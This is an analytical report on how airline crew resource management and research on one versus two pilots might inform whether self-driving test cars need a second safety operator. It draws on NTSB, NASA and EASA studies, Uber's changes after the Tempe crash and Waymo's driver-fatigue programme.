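When the first officer finally said they were going to lose an engine, the captain asked why. "Fuel," the first officer said. All four engines failed, and at about 6:15 p.m. the aircraft crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport. Eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant died.

The NTSB named the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to the crew's advisories as the probable cause. It also found that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how serious the situation was or not managed to convey their concern to the captain. Both had raised the subject, but they mostly gave the fuel in pounds, and the captain still had to work out how long it would last. At the average rate of the last 37 minutes, 3,000 pounds was enough for roughly 16 minutes. A warning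 in minutes, such as "We have to land within ten minutes," would have been much harder to overlook.

Poor teamwork in the cockpit played a significant part in more than 60 jet accidents worldwide between 1968 and 1976. In 1979, NASA held a workshop with the airline industry on how crews coordinate and use all the help available to them (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990). Airlines began to offer courses in cockpit resource management, later renamed crew resource management (CRM) to include people outside the cockpit, such as flight attendants and dispatchers. According to Sellards's *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, USAir's course began in 1979, and its designers interviewed pilots to find out what the problem was.

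### What CRM training achieves

CRM courses teach pilots to brief each other before a flight, gather information, make decisions together and speak up about errors. According to the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the FAA's 1993 guidance divided the training into three parts. Pilots first learn the ideas through lectures, group exercises and videos. They then practise regularly as full crews in a simulator and get feedback based on recordings of their performance. Finally, instructors and managers keep reinforcing the same habits in everyday flying.

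The best evidence that teamwork training works concerns pilots' attitudes. Research by NASA and the FAA found that attitudes improved after the first course but tended to slip back without effective refresher training. A company that gave its test-car operators a single afternoon of teamwork training could expect the same pattern.

CRM's effect on accidents is much harder to establish. The passenger death rate on US airlines fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. CRM may have contributed, but airlines adopted it voluntarily and at different times, and aircraft and warning systems were also improving. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *Human Factors* that pilot performance still contributed to about 30% of the 169 major-airline accidents that the NTSB investigated in detail from 1983 to 1995. That figure cannot show how many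 accidents CRM prevented, because errors that a crew catches rarely appear in accident records.

A test-car company most needs to know whether CRM training changes what pilots do in the cockpit. The most relevant studies measure how often pilots catch each other's errors, but they don't compare crews with and without the training.

### How often pilots miss each other's errors

The NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions, including United 173. (One was officially an incident.) It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures by one crew member to catch or challenge another's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and 53 of the 70 were failures to catch an error that the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

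The 84% figure comes only from accidents in which the NTSB had already faulted the crew, so it doesn't show how often monitoring fails overall. The NTSB also could not tell whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. Crews need better ways of watching if they are missing errors, but permission to speak if they are staying silent.

First officers made 54 of the 70 monitoring errors, which is about the share one would expect, since they were monitoring on more than 80% of the accident flights. The errors they most often let pass were captains' poor decisions, mostly failures to act, such as continuing an approach that the crew should have abandoned.

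The NTSB suggested why a captain's failure to act is hard for a first officer to challenge. It is less noticeable than a wrong action. The captain may still be about to act, so there is no obvious moment to speak, and the first officer can keep hoping the problem will correct itself. Questioning a decision can also look like questioning the captain's authority.

A second operator in a test car also has no obvious moment to speak up, because the car may still be about to brake. A warning becomes less useful the longer the operator waits to see whether it will.

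Accident reports leave out the ordinary flights on which crews caught their errors, or missed them without consequences. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, filled this gap. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 normal flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from procedure he could see, however minor. He counted 899, or 15 per flight:

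| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, navigation and other primary procedures | 314 | 35% |
| Use of checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring, such as missed call-outs | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

A deviation counted as caught if the pilots corrected it or just discussed it. Pilots most often caught deviations that other people or the aircraft would soon have made obvious. For example, they caught 25 of 33 lapses in coordination with air traffic control, but only 1 of 113 cases of a pilot skipping a required check.

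Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of deviations on about half of the flights. They could see no consequences from 89% of these deviations, while 9% put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or heading. They estimated that pilots made errors on well under 1% of the occasions when they could have. Pilots may also have noticed some trivial slips and sensibly ignored them.

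Even so, the catch rates are low for a system that depends on one pilot backing up the other. With high dependence in Swain and Guttmann's model, a second person who normally misses 10% of errors would still catch 45% of what the first missed. These crews caught 35% of the deviations in primary procedures, and that probably includes some that pilots noticed in their own work. Dismukes and Berman cite higher figures from other researchers, whose studies found that crews caught 36% of all errors in an audit of airline flights and 63% in a simulator. They suggest that their own figure is lower partly because they counted very minor deviations.

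Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations, and first officers caught 12.1%. This may be because captains have more experience and find it easier to correct a junior colleague, whereas a first officer who kept pointing out small slips would make the cockpit tense. First officers were still catching a smaller share three decades after the workshop that launched CRM.

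The study had only one observer, so nobody could check his judgements, and he sometimes had to infer where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. The crews knew he was there, which probably made them more careful than usual.

A second pilot is also no safeguard when both pilots misread a situation in the same way. Dismukes and Berman describe the 2005 crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737, whose pilots failed to notice, during preflight preparations and on two checklists, that the cabin pressure control was still set to manual. When the cabin pressure alarm sounded, they apparently mistook it for a different alarm, and they kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died.

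### Northwest 188

On October 21, 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus with 144 passengers flew past its destination, Minneapolis, because both pilots had stopped paying attention, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

It began when the first officer acknowledged a controller's instruction to change radio frequency but never completed the change. The NTSB thinks this was probably around the time the captain left for the toilet. A flight attendant was in the cockpit for security reasons, which may have distracted the first officer, and the captain was not there to notice the mistake.

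When the captain came back, the pilots began to talk about a confusing new system for choosing their monthly schedules. Although the airline prohibited laptops in the cockpit, the captain took one out to show the results of his latest request. A few minutes later the first officer took one out too and began to explain the system.

The aircraft was out of radio contact for about 1 hour 17 minutes. The airline sent it text messages, which arrived without a sound, and the cockpit displays showed at least nine messages about the flight's progress. The pilots noticed none of them. The captain later thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes. Finally, a flight attendant called the cockpit to ask when they would land. The captain looked at the navigation display and saw that they were over Wisconsin. The pilots turned round and landed safely.

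A colleague in the next seat is supposed to make it awkward to get out a laptop or phone. Here, one pilot getting out a laptop led the other to do the same. They were interested in the same problem, and their conversation gave each of them a reason to believe that a few more minutes would do no harm. It ended when someone outside the cockpit asked about something else. The equivalent for a test car would be a supervisor who watches live video or calls the crew from time to time.

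Air traffic controllers, another safeguard, took nearly 30 minutes to identify the flight as out of contact. Controllers told the NTSB that they lost contact with aircraft several times a shift and usually regained it quickly, and the agency concluded that this had probably made them complacent.

A single incident cannot show how often this happens, and a long cruise on autopilot probably makes it more tempting than city traffic does. The pilots also had far longer to recover than anyone in a car would, because an aircraft at 37,000 feet can fly straight for an hour with nobody watching and still land safely.

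### What a test-car crew can copy

| | Airline cockpit | Two-person test car |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Often a minute or more, but only seconds near the ground | Two to four seconds for an attentive driver in Tempe |
| Controls | Both pilots can fly | Usually only the driver can brake and steer |
| Qualification | Both pilots must be able to fly by hand | Uber trained operators for both jobs; Nissan paired a driver with a test engineer |
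| Call-outs | Set words at set points, with an expected reply | Some crews had routines, such as Uber's "check" |
| Written limits | Numbers for height, speed and descent that trigger a challenge | Uber listed events that required a takeover, such as running a red light |

Two challenges followed by a takeover will not work when a person steps into the road, because a test-car crew has less time to react than an airline crew. The procedure could work for problems that build up slowly, especially a driver who is no longer watching. Under a two-challenge rule, a second operator in Rafaela Vasquez's car could have said "eyes up" the first time she looked at her phone, repeated it the second time and ended the test after that.

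The second operator would need authority to end the test, and a brake pedal in case the driver did not respond. A second steering wheel would be harder to fit. The spoken handover would also have to change, because a pilot says "I have control" while taking over, but a second operator who sees a pedestrian has to brake first and explain afterwards. The company would have to practise this with its crews so that the driver did not react to unexpected braking by pressing the accelerator or steering the wrong way.

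Equal qualification is easier to copy, because a company can train everyone for both seats and have them swap. But a car crew has to pull over and change seats to exchange roles, which pilots can do by speaking. A driver who needs to read a message therefore has to leave it to the second operator or stop the car.

In an older NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains who were flying took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine than captains who were monitoring. This suggests another use for the second operator, since someone who is busy controlling a vehicle has less attention to spare for a difficult decision. TuSimple's rule that the driver makes every decision suits a sudden manoeuvre. Deciding whether to continue a test when the software is behaving oddly allows more time, and a company could let either operator end the test.

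Call-outs are easy to introduce, but crews may not keep making them. Of the 899 deviations that Dismukes and Berman recorded, 140 were late or missing calls of "one thousand to go". The autopilot nearly always levels off correctly, so the call seems pointless, but it can catch a wrongly entered altitude. A test-car crew that had to name every cyclist and stop sign would make far more calls than pilots do, and would probably start skipping them sooner. It may be better to require call-outs only at the most dangerous places on the route.

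Of the five features, written limits may be the most useful to copy. Uber's examples describe a car that is already doing something dangerous. A cockpit limit is meant to trigger a challenge while there is still time to put things right. For a test car, such limits might include:

- the driver looking away from the road for more than two seconds;
- a person near the road whom the driver has named but the screen does not show;
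- the car not having begun to slow by a set distance from a red light or an occupied crossing.

The company would have to set that last distance early enough for the driver to stop after hearing the call.

Badly timed duties can undo the benefit of a second person in an aircraft or a test vehicle. According to the FAA, one airline required pilots to make a passenger announcement whenever the aircraft passed through 10,000 feet. This distracted one pilot just when the crew was likely to receive new altitudes and radio frequencies, and the airline dropped the rule after reviewing its procedures. In a test vehicle, tagging events can distract the second operator at equally bad moments.

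Airline experience can also help companies decide which operators to pair. In the NTSB's review, 11 of the 15 accidents with available information happened on the first day the captain and first officer had flown together. This alone doesn't establish that new pairs are riskier, because nobody knows how many safe flights also had new pairs. But Dismukes and Berman found substantially more deviations among crews on their first flight or first day together. However, people who know and trust each other well may check each other less carefully. A company could keep two operators together for several days so that they learn each other's habits, then change the pairs before they get too comfortable.

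Test-vehicle developers have adopted at least some of these airline practices. The clearest documented example is TuSimple, which took some of its crew rules from aviation. Uber trained its operators in communication after the crash. Rules and a course are easier to adopt than the rest of CRM. The FAA's version also has crews practise together regularly and review recordings of their performance. A test-car company could do this cheaply because its cars already film the people inside.

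## What changes when one pilot flies instead of two

When one pilot flies an airliner built for two, performance drops most after something breaks. The lone pilot has to fly, talk to controllers and diagnose the fault, with nobody to check their decisions. NASA measured the drop by giving the same failures to pilots working alone and in pairs. No developer of self-driving cars seems to have published a similar comparison of one operator with two.

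### NASA's simulator experiment

NASA ran the experiment with the FAA to find out what pilots contribute to safety, and what automation would have to do before airlines could fly with fewer of them. Bailey and colleagues published the overall results in 2017, which Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, summarises. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 pairs, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator between Denver and Albuquerque. They flew in three arrangements:

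- both pilots working throughout;
- one pilot working while the other rested, cut off from the sights and sounds of the cockpit, and able to return only after a two-minute delay;
- one pilot alone.

The researchers introduced six failures: false airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, a broken generator drive shaft, the loss of both generators, and a rudder trim that moved by itself. The table shows results for three of them, with six crews or lone pilots in each arrangement.

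| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Drive shaft: chose the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Drive shaft: flying pilot's safety rating (1 is best, 7 is worst) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Both generators: diverted to the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

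The hydraulic leak disconnected the autopilot, so lone pilots had to fly by hand while they looked for the checklist. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) reports that two of the six lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One had selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. The other worked on the fault for nearly ten minutes while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. Controllers had already cleared that descent, but the pilot had not expected it to begin. Both landed safely, as did everyone else who had this failure.

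When the drive shaft broke, lone pilots started a checklist as quickly as pairs did, after about 100 seconds, but it was usually the wrong one. One lone pilot was too busy to run any checklist. The right one disconnects the drive before it can damage the generator further or start a fire. Three of six pairs ran it, compared with one of six lone pilots, a gap that could easily be chance. Lone pilots rated their workload at 67 out of 100, compared with 42 to 47 in the other arrangements, but Kramer, Etherington and colleagues found in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* that this difference was not statistically significant either. Across all the failures, however, workload was significantly higher for pilots flying alone.

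Losing both generators was much harder to handle. The pilots had no autopilot for the rest of the flight, and the battery would run most of their remaining instruments for only about 30 minutes. All six lone pilots quickly turned back to Denver, where the clouds were 500 feet above the ground. None of them asked about better weather elsewhere. Three of the two-pilot crews did ask, and they landed at Grand Junction, where the cloud base was 10,000 feet. One lone pilot landed without flaps at 200 knots, about 60 knots too fast, and ran off the side of the runway before getting back onto it. A crew whose captain had been resting also ran off the side.

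A second pilot did not help when neither pilot understood the problem. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* that 17 of the 18 crews in this scenario lost cabin pressure and none knew how to restore it. Some said that in a real aircraft their ears would have warned them earlier. But the pairs had similar training and therefore the same gap in their knowledge, which is one of the causes of dependence that Swain and Guttmann described.

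The crews with a resting pilot show how long a second person takes to become useful. After the hydraulic leak, they were about as quick as full pairs, not counting the two-minute wait. After the drive shaft broke, they needed about 20 seconds more because the flying pilot had to explain the situation. After the generators failed, they performed worse than full pairs all the way to landing, although six crews are too few to be sure why.

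Overall, pilots considered flying alone unacceptable even when nothing went wrong. Lone pilots made more errors than crews with a resting pilot, but crews with both pilots working made errors too, and the researchers had not finished analysing the errors. The safety ratings are the opinions of pilots, who have an interest in keeping two people in the cockpit. The pilots also had no extra training or new equipment for flying alone, so the results are probably worse than they would be in a cockpit designed for one.

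### The European research

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began to study two ways of relaxing this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight.

The agency commissioned simulator experiments, a survey of pilots and reviews of earlier research. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used these to compare today's flights with the first idea, in which one pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours. They found several unsolved problems.

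A lone pilot has no colleague in the cockpit to notice incapacitation. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available instrument can detect all the signs a colleague can, which include sweating, odd inputs and strange answers to questions. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes but would find most problems later than a second pilot would.

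Fatigue was also a problem. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying alone had a comfortable or lower workload and were bored. If they had to wake the resting pilot, that pilot might be little help at first, since grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on how crews handled an engine fire, but it had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

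Workload could rise sharply after a complex failure, though it varied a lot between crews. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited. One lone pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this kind of cross-check. They also noted that a lone pilot who has to stay in the seat can't use the toilet.

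To make up for the missing pilot, they thought an aircraft would need to:

- detect full or partial incapacitation about as well as a colleague does, and keep flying safely until the resting pilot takes over;
- keep an autopilot working after a system failure;
- guide the pilot through the recovery steps and work out how the failure affects the aircraft's performance;
- check the pilot's actions and decisions;
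- summarise what happened during the rest period for the returning pilot.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that nobody could yet show that the cruise proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. This is weaker than a finding that it is dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well several of the planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. But since the manufacturers were proposing the change, it was reasonable to expect them to provide the evidence.

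EASA now wants airlines to use new cockpit technology with two pilots first. Its proposed "Smart Cockpit" would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and performance, and prevent security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews only if this technology proves its value on ordinary flights. It called single-pilot airline flights "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). By September 2026, EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Such requirements could help bring the technology into use, but they would not by themselves let an airline remove a pilot.

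### The arguments over smaller crews

The industry's case for single-pilot flight begins with the shrinking of cockpit crews. The de Havilland Comet of 1952 had four people in the cockpit, the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had three, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 has two, according to ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019). The original reason for going down to one pilot was cost, and a possible pilot shortage has since become another. Manufacturers told EASA that automation can already handle long stretches of cruise flight with one pilot at the controls. After the agency published its findings, Airbus said it expected pilots to "remain at the heart of operations".

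The earlier removal of the flight engineer offers limited reassurance about flying with one pilot, because it left two pilots to check each other. A single pilot has no one else in the cockpit to catch mistakes. The savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues did not expect extended minimum-crew flights to bring economic benefits unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of such plans.

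Pilots' unions argue that a lone pilot has too much to do in an emergency. *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, by the US union ALPA, cites the NASA experiment as evidence that flying alone leads to more mistakes and dropped tasks. The experiment supports this for today's cockpits. ALPA also points to emergencies that two-pilot crews survived, such as the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, but these can't show what one pilot would have done.

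IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and says that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. This is a prediction about unfinished systems, and the NASA researchers were more open to the possibility that automation could. The unions have a financial interest in the outcome, as do manufacturers that want to sell aircraft. The transport workers' federation (ITF) says plainly that jobs are a concern in *Safety Starts With 2*, which presents smaller cockpit crews as the start of job cuts across aviation.

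### Why accident rates don't settle the question

Some small business jets fly with one pilot and others with two, but no sound comparison of their accident rates by crew size seems to exist. The closest recent figure, for Cessna Citation jets, comes from the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026).

Since 1984, the FAA had granted exemptions that let pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation jets that normally require two pilots. In September 2026 it announced it was ending them. Its review of 18 years of accidents found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot flights in Cessna jets from a lighter certification category. Because both groups had only one pilot, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding a second.

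It also does not show that the aircraft's design caused the difference. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, so jets that flew twice as many hours would have twice the rate even if each hour were equally safe. The FAA also found incomplete training records, improper flight tests and some falsified paperwork. Thirteen of the 14 training providers in one category lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. Poor training and weak oversight could therefore explain some or all of the gap.

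A direct comparison of one pilot with two would have similar problems. An owner flying alone and a company's professional crew differ in experience, training and supervision, and they may fly different aircraft to different airports. These differences could exaggerate the benefit of a second pilot. The comparison can also understate that benefit if operators add a second pilot for their most difficult flights.

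Waymo's 2018 rule of sending two people out with new software and in new cities would introduce this second bias into crash rates for test cars. Suppose a second operator halves the crash rate on any given drive, but the company uses pairs only on drives three times as risky. The pairs would then crash 1.5 times as often per mile as operators working alone, and the company might conclude that the second person was useless. To avoid this, it would have to assign one or two operators at random to similar drives. Because crashes are rare, it would also have to compare something more common, such as late takeovers.

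### What applies to a test car

In NASA's simulator, the second pilot was most useful when the workload suddenly increased. One pilot could fly while the other looked for a checklist or a better airport. Even two-pilot crews took an average of 0.9 minutes to start the right checklist after the hydraulic leak. An emergency like the one in Tempe lasts only a few seconds, so a crew has no time to divide the work. Most of what a second operator could take over, such as calling the base and writing up the event, comes afterwards.

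The three failures in the table also set off warning lights, so the results mostly measure how well pilots deal with a problem they know about. A test-car operator, by contrast, often has to notice without any warning that the ADS has missed something.

The quiet hours in the European experiments are more like a test drive. A lone pilot with too little to do became bored and sleepy, and a colleague could have noticed. But if a second operator took 90 seconds to realise that the driver was no longer alert, a car travelling at 45 mph would cover more than a mile. The second operator therefore has to act before there is any hazard on the road, at the first signs of drowsiness or distraction, such as Rafaela Vasquez's repeated looks at her phone in Tempe.

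A second operator who has been typing on the laptop for a minute has to look up and work out what is happening before helping, much as NASA's resting pilots needed a briefing when they returned. In the simulator, this delayed a crew by about 20 seconds, and a car crew rarely has that long. The second operator can still help by reporting problems on the screen while they are small. For example, if the ADS keeps losing track of parked cars, the pair can end the test before it loses track of a person.

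## The return to two operators and the conditions for sending one

Uber went back to two operators per car when it resumed testing on public roads on December 20, 2018, nine months after the Tempe crash. It also slowed the cars down, limited operators' time at the wheel and installed a camera to watch the driver. Waymo also added second operators that year, after one of its lone drivers reportedly fell asleep. It later published a programme for keeping test drivers alert that doesn't require a second operator.

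### Uber's restart

Uber renamed its operators "mission specialists" and required two in every car at all times, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. The specialist in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in an emergency. The one in the passenger seat tagged events on the tablet and, in the NTSB's words, acted as a "redundant monitor" of the road and the automated driving system.

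The second operator's written duties now included watching the road. Tagging could still make that person look down just after a takeover, but it was quicker on the tablet than on the old laptop, which left more time to look outside.

All specialists had at least 30 hours of training before they could operate a car. For those who had worked under the old system, the training focused on driving skills and communication between the two operators. Uber also added yearly recertification, which is sensible because airline pilots' attitudes to teamwork slipped back without refresher courses.

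Before the crash, an operator could drive for up to 10 hours between rest periods and had to take a break only after four and a half hours at the wheel. Afterward, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two.

That limit removes much of the saving from sending people out alone. Two specialists who swap seats can test a car for eight hours, or four hours per employee. A lone specialist under the same limit also provides four hours. The company gains only if it has other useful work for that person during the rest of the shift.

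### The attention camera

Uber's new camera system, made by Nauto, monitored the specialist in the driver's seat. If the specialist looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching. Supervisors no longer had to wait for a complaint from a colleague or a passing driver before checking the video.

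Whether a chime would have saved Elaine Herzberg depends on how long the system waited before sounding it. Rafaela Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact. If a chime had sounded three seconds later, and she had looked up at once and taken the same 1.7 seconds to brake as she did that night, the car would have stopped about 5 feet short of Herzberg, by the stopping-distance method. A chime after four seconds would have left Vasquez almost no time to brake.

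The reports to the supervisor might have done more. Vasquez looked down so often during the trip that the system would have sent many reports well before the crash. A supervisor who read them as they arrived could have called her or ended the test. Reading them the next morning would have been too late to save Herzberg, although Vasquez might not have started the video if she had expected Uber to find out.

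A camera can show where drivers are looking but not whether they have noticed a hazard. Drivers in the simulator experiment by Nkusi and colleagues had similar camera warnings, and some still nearly collided.

Uber's camera also covered only one of the two seats, so the second specialist could not expect it to provide the individual feedback that kept up people's effort in the Berlin experiments.

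### What the restart can show

The new test route was a one-mile loop near Uber's Pittsburgh headquarters, and the cars drove it at no more than 25 mph. A second operator's warning is much more useful at that speed. Suppose again that it takes three seconds in total for the second operator to notice a pedestrian and shout, and for a distracted driver to start braking. The car then needs about 130 feet to stop from the moment the pedestrian comes into view, compared with about 270 feet at 45 mph.

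The route must also have been dull. A lap at 25 mph takes 2.4 minutes, so a specialist could pass the same buildings up to 50 times before the required break. A colleague's company may matter more on such a route than on a varied one.

At the same time, Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, revised its own software, and stopped delaying the brakes in an emergency. It also moved its training team into a new safety department, separate from the people running the tests. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern, which gave people like Robbie Miller a formal alternative to emailing executives.

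Uber changed so many things at once that its later record can't show how much the second person contributed. Crashes were also too rare for a short period of driving to be informative. Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents while its cars drove at least two million miles, which is at most one every 54,000 miles. A car on the new loop could cover at most 200 miles in an eight-hour day. Even at the old rate, it would have had about one incident every 270 days of driving.

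The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera together began to address the poor oversight that had contributed to the crash, but it did not try to separate their effects. It saw Uber's plan for a company-wide system of managing safety risks as a start too. Uber expected the system to take four to five years to put fully in place.

### Waymo's sleeping driver

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo test minivan hit the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* summarises an investigation by The Information. People who said they had seen the video described a lone driver who appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. The driver's foot then pressed the accelerator, which switched off the ADS.

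The car rang a bell to signal the change to manual driving and then sounded another alert, according to TaxiPoint's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep*. The driver did not respond to either. Nobody was hurt, and the driver took the minivan back to base with a damaged wheel and bumper.

Waymo told California regulators that the driver "disengaged from autonomous mode and let the vehicle drift out of its lane". That sentence doesn't mention that the driver was asleep, so anyone who read it alone would probably assume a botched takeover.

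A second operator is well placed to prevent this kind of failure. In Tempe, a colleague watching the road would have had a second or two to give a useful warning, but drowsiness usually builds up over minutes, and someone in the passenger seat could have noticed it and started a conversation or ended the drive. Once the driver's foot had switched off the ADS, the colleague would have had much less time to wake the driver or grab the wheel.

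Waymo had allowed single drivers since 2015. Jalopnik later reported that the company had recently gone from two operators to one, which may mean that it had extended the practice to more of its cars.

At a meeting after the crash, someone raised the concern that contract drivers were spending too long on the road, and was told that drivers could stop whenever they felt the need. Jalopnik doubted that contract workers would feel free to do so, though Waymo said it did not judge individual drivers by their average mileage.

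Waymo then reportedly put two people in the car for all night-time testing, with the second monitoring the first. By November it had also added co-drivers to day shifts and was installing cameras to detect drivers falling asleep, according to Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018).

Waymo's reasons for sending a second person had therefore broadened. Under its March rule, it sent one where the car was most likely to make mistakes. Later that year, it added co-drivers because the driver might fall asleep, which can happen just as easily in a car with proven software.

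### How Waymo keeps test drivers alert

Waymo had known about the problem for years. In the early days of Google's self-driving project, volunteers testing the cars became distracted or drowsy despite instructions to pay attention, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*. The company concluded that the safest solution was a car that never needed a human to take over, but until it had one, it still needed people to supervise its cars.

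Waymo (2020) describes a programme to manage two kinds of fatigue, one from lack of rest and the other from having too little to do. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute helped to review it. The programme follows drivers through the shift:

- **On arrival**, they take a test of how quickly and accurately they respond to unpredictable signals. Poor results suggest that someone has not had enough rest.
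- **In the car**, an automated system alerts them if they close their eyes or look away from the road.
- **During monotonous stretches**, small tasks give them something to do and show whether they are still responsive.
- **When the car switches to manual driving**, a follow-up alert checks that they meant to take over.
- **After each break**, they fill in a survey about how tired they are, and Waymo may suggest more breaks.

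*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) sets out a fuller version built around preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue. The alert can include a sound, a vibration under the seat and a flashing light, and the system can send live video to a remote reviewer, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022). Waymo can also give a driver who is too tired to drive other work for the day.

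The follow-up alert addresses the mistake in the Mountain View crash, where the driver turned off the ADS by accident. But that driver had already slept through two sounds, so a vibrating seat and a remote reviewer seem more likely to help than another sound.

None of these measures requires a second person in the car. The table compares them with what a second operator can do.

| Second operator's function | Waymo's substitute | What remains uncovered |
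|---|---|---|
| Notice a drowsy or distracted driver | Camera, alerts and remote reviewers | A driver who faces the road but is thinking about something else |
| Discourage phone use | Camera | Brief looks that do not trigger an alert |
| Keep the driver company | Small in-car tasks | Most of the time between tasks |
| Ask how the driver is feeling | Surveys | Drivers who hide their fatigue or don't recognise it |
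| Take a turn at the wheel | Breaks and flexible schedules | Testing stops while the driver rests |
| Compare the screen with the street | None | Objects that the ADS has missed |
| Watch the road | None | Hazards that the driver has missed |
| Log events | None | Tagging and notes |

The last three gaps are unsurprising in a fatigue programme, but they matter if a company wants the programme to replace a second person. An alert driver can still miss a pedestrian, and there is no one else in the car to notice. The driver may also have to do the logging. Safety drivers in Waymo's ride-hailing service were there to note anomalies as well as to take over in an emergency, according to VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*.

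#### In-car tasks

Either the driver or the software can start one of the programme's tasks. Axios gives the example of pressing a button on the steering wheel during a long period of inactivity. CleanTechnica describes something like a quiz, in which the driver uses a button to answer questions about the weather or road conditions.

A button on the wheel is better than a tablet because the driver can keep looking ahead. Answering a question about road conditions may even require looking ahead, as call-outs do. But the software can only prompt the driver about things it has detected, whereas a colleague who looks outside might mention a cyclist it has missed.

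Tasks are also a slow way to detect sleep. If one arrives every ten minutes, a driver who dozes off just after answering could sleep for almost ten minutes, or nearly 11 miles at 65 mph, before missing the next. The camera should detect this much sooner, so the tasks are probably most useful for keeping the driver awake.

Software might eventually provide conversation as well. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) studies chatbots as a remedy for the fatigue from having too little to do in an automated car. A chatbot could keep a driver talking for hours, but it could not detect that the driver had taken out a phone unless the company connected it to a camera.

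#### Surveys and remote staff

Waymo's surveys depend on drivers recognising their own condition and reporting it honestly. CleanTechnica reports that the company does not intend the surveys as a measure of performance, which helps with honesty. Favaro told Axios that cameras could help but were not enough without training, regular self-assessments and frequent breaks. That is a developer's judgement of its own methods, but it fits the simulator evidence on camera warnings.

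Remote reviewers come closest to replacing a colleague. Because they are not in the car or talking with the driver, they are less likely to lose attention at the same moment. In 2018, Waymo staff were already watching its test cars from control rooms. Efrati reports in *Troubled Waymo Worker Shows Human Problems Continue* that some of them, called "guardian angels", could press a button to stop a vehicle. Second operators at other companies often had no such control.

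A button in a control room is still a poor defence against someone stepping into the road, because the video has to reach the reviewer, who then has to recognise the danger and send the command back. The button is better suited to cases where the driver does not respond to alerts, provided that the car can stop somewhere safe.

### What guidance says about crew size

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published J3018, its guidelines for testing self-driving vehicles on public roads, in 2015. The guidelines assumed that a person inside the vehicle would supervise. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, SAE's updated advice is to use two people "to better manage workload and keep each other attentive". The driver can then concentrate on the road while the other person enters data.

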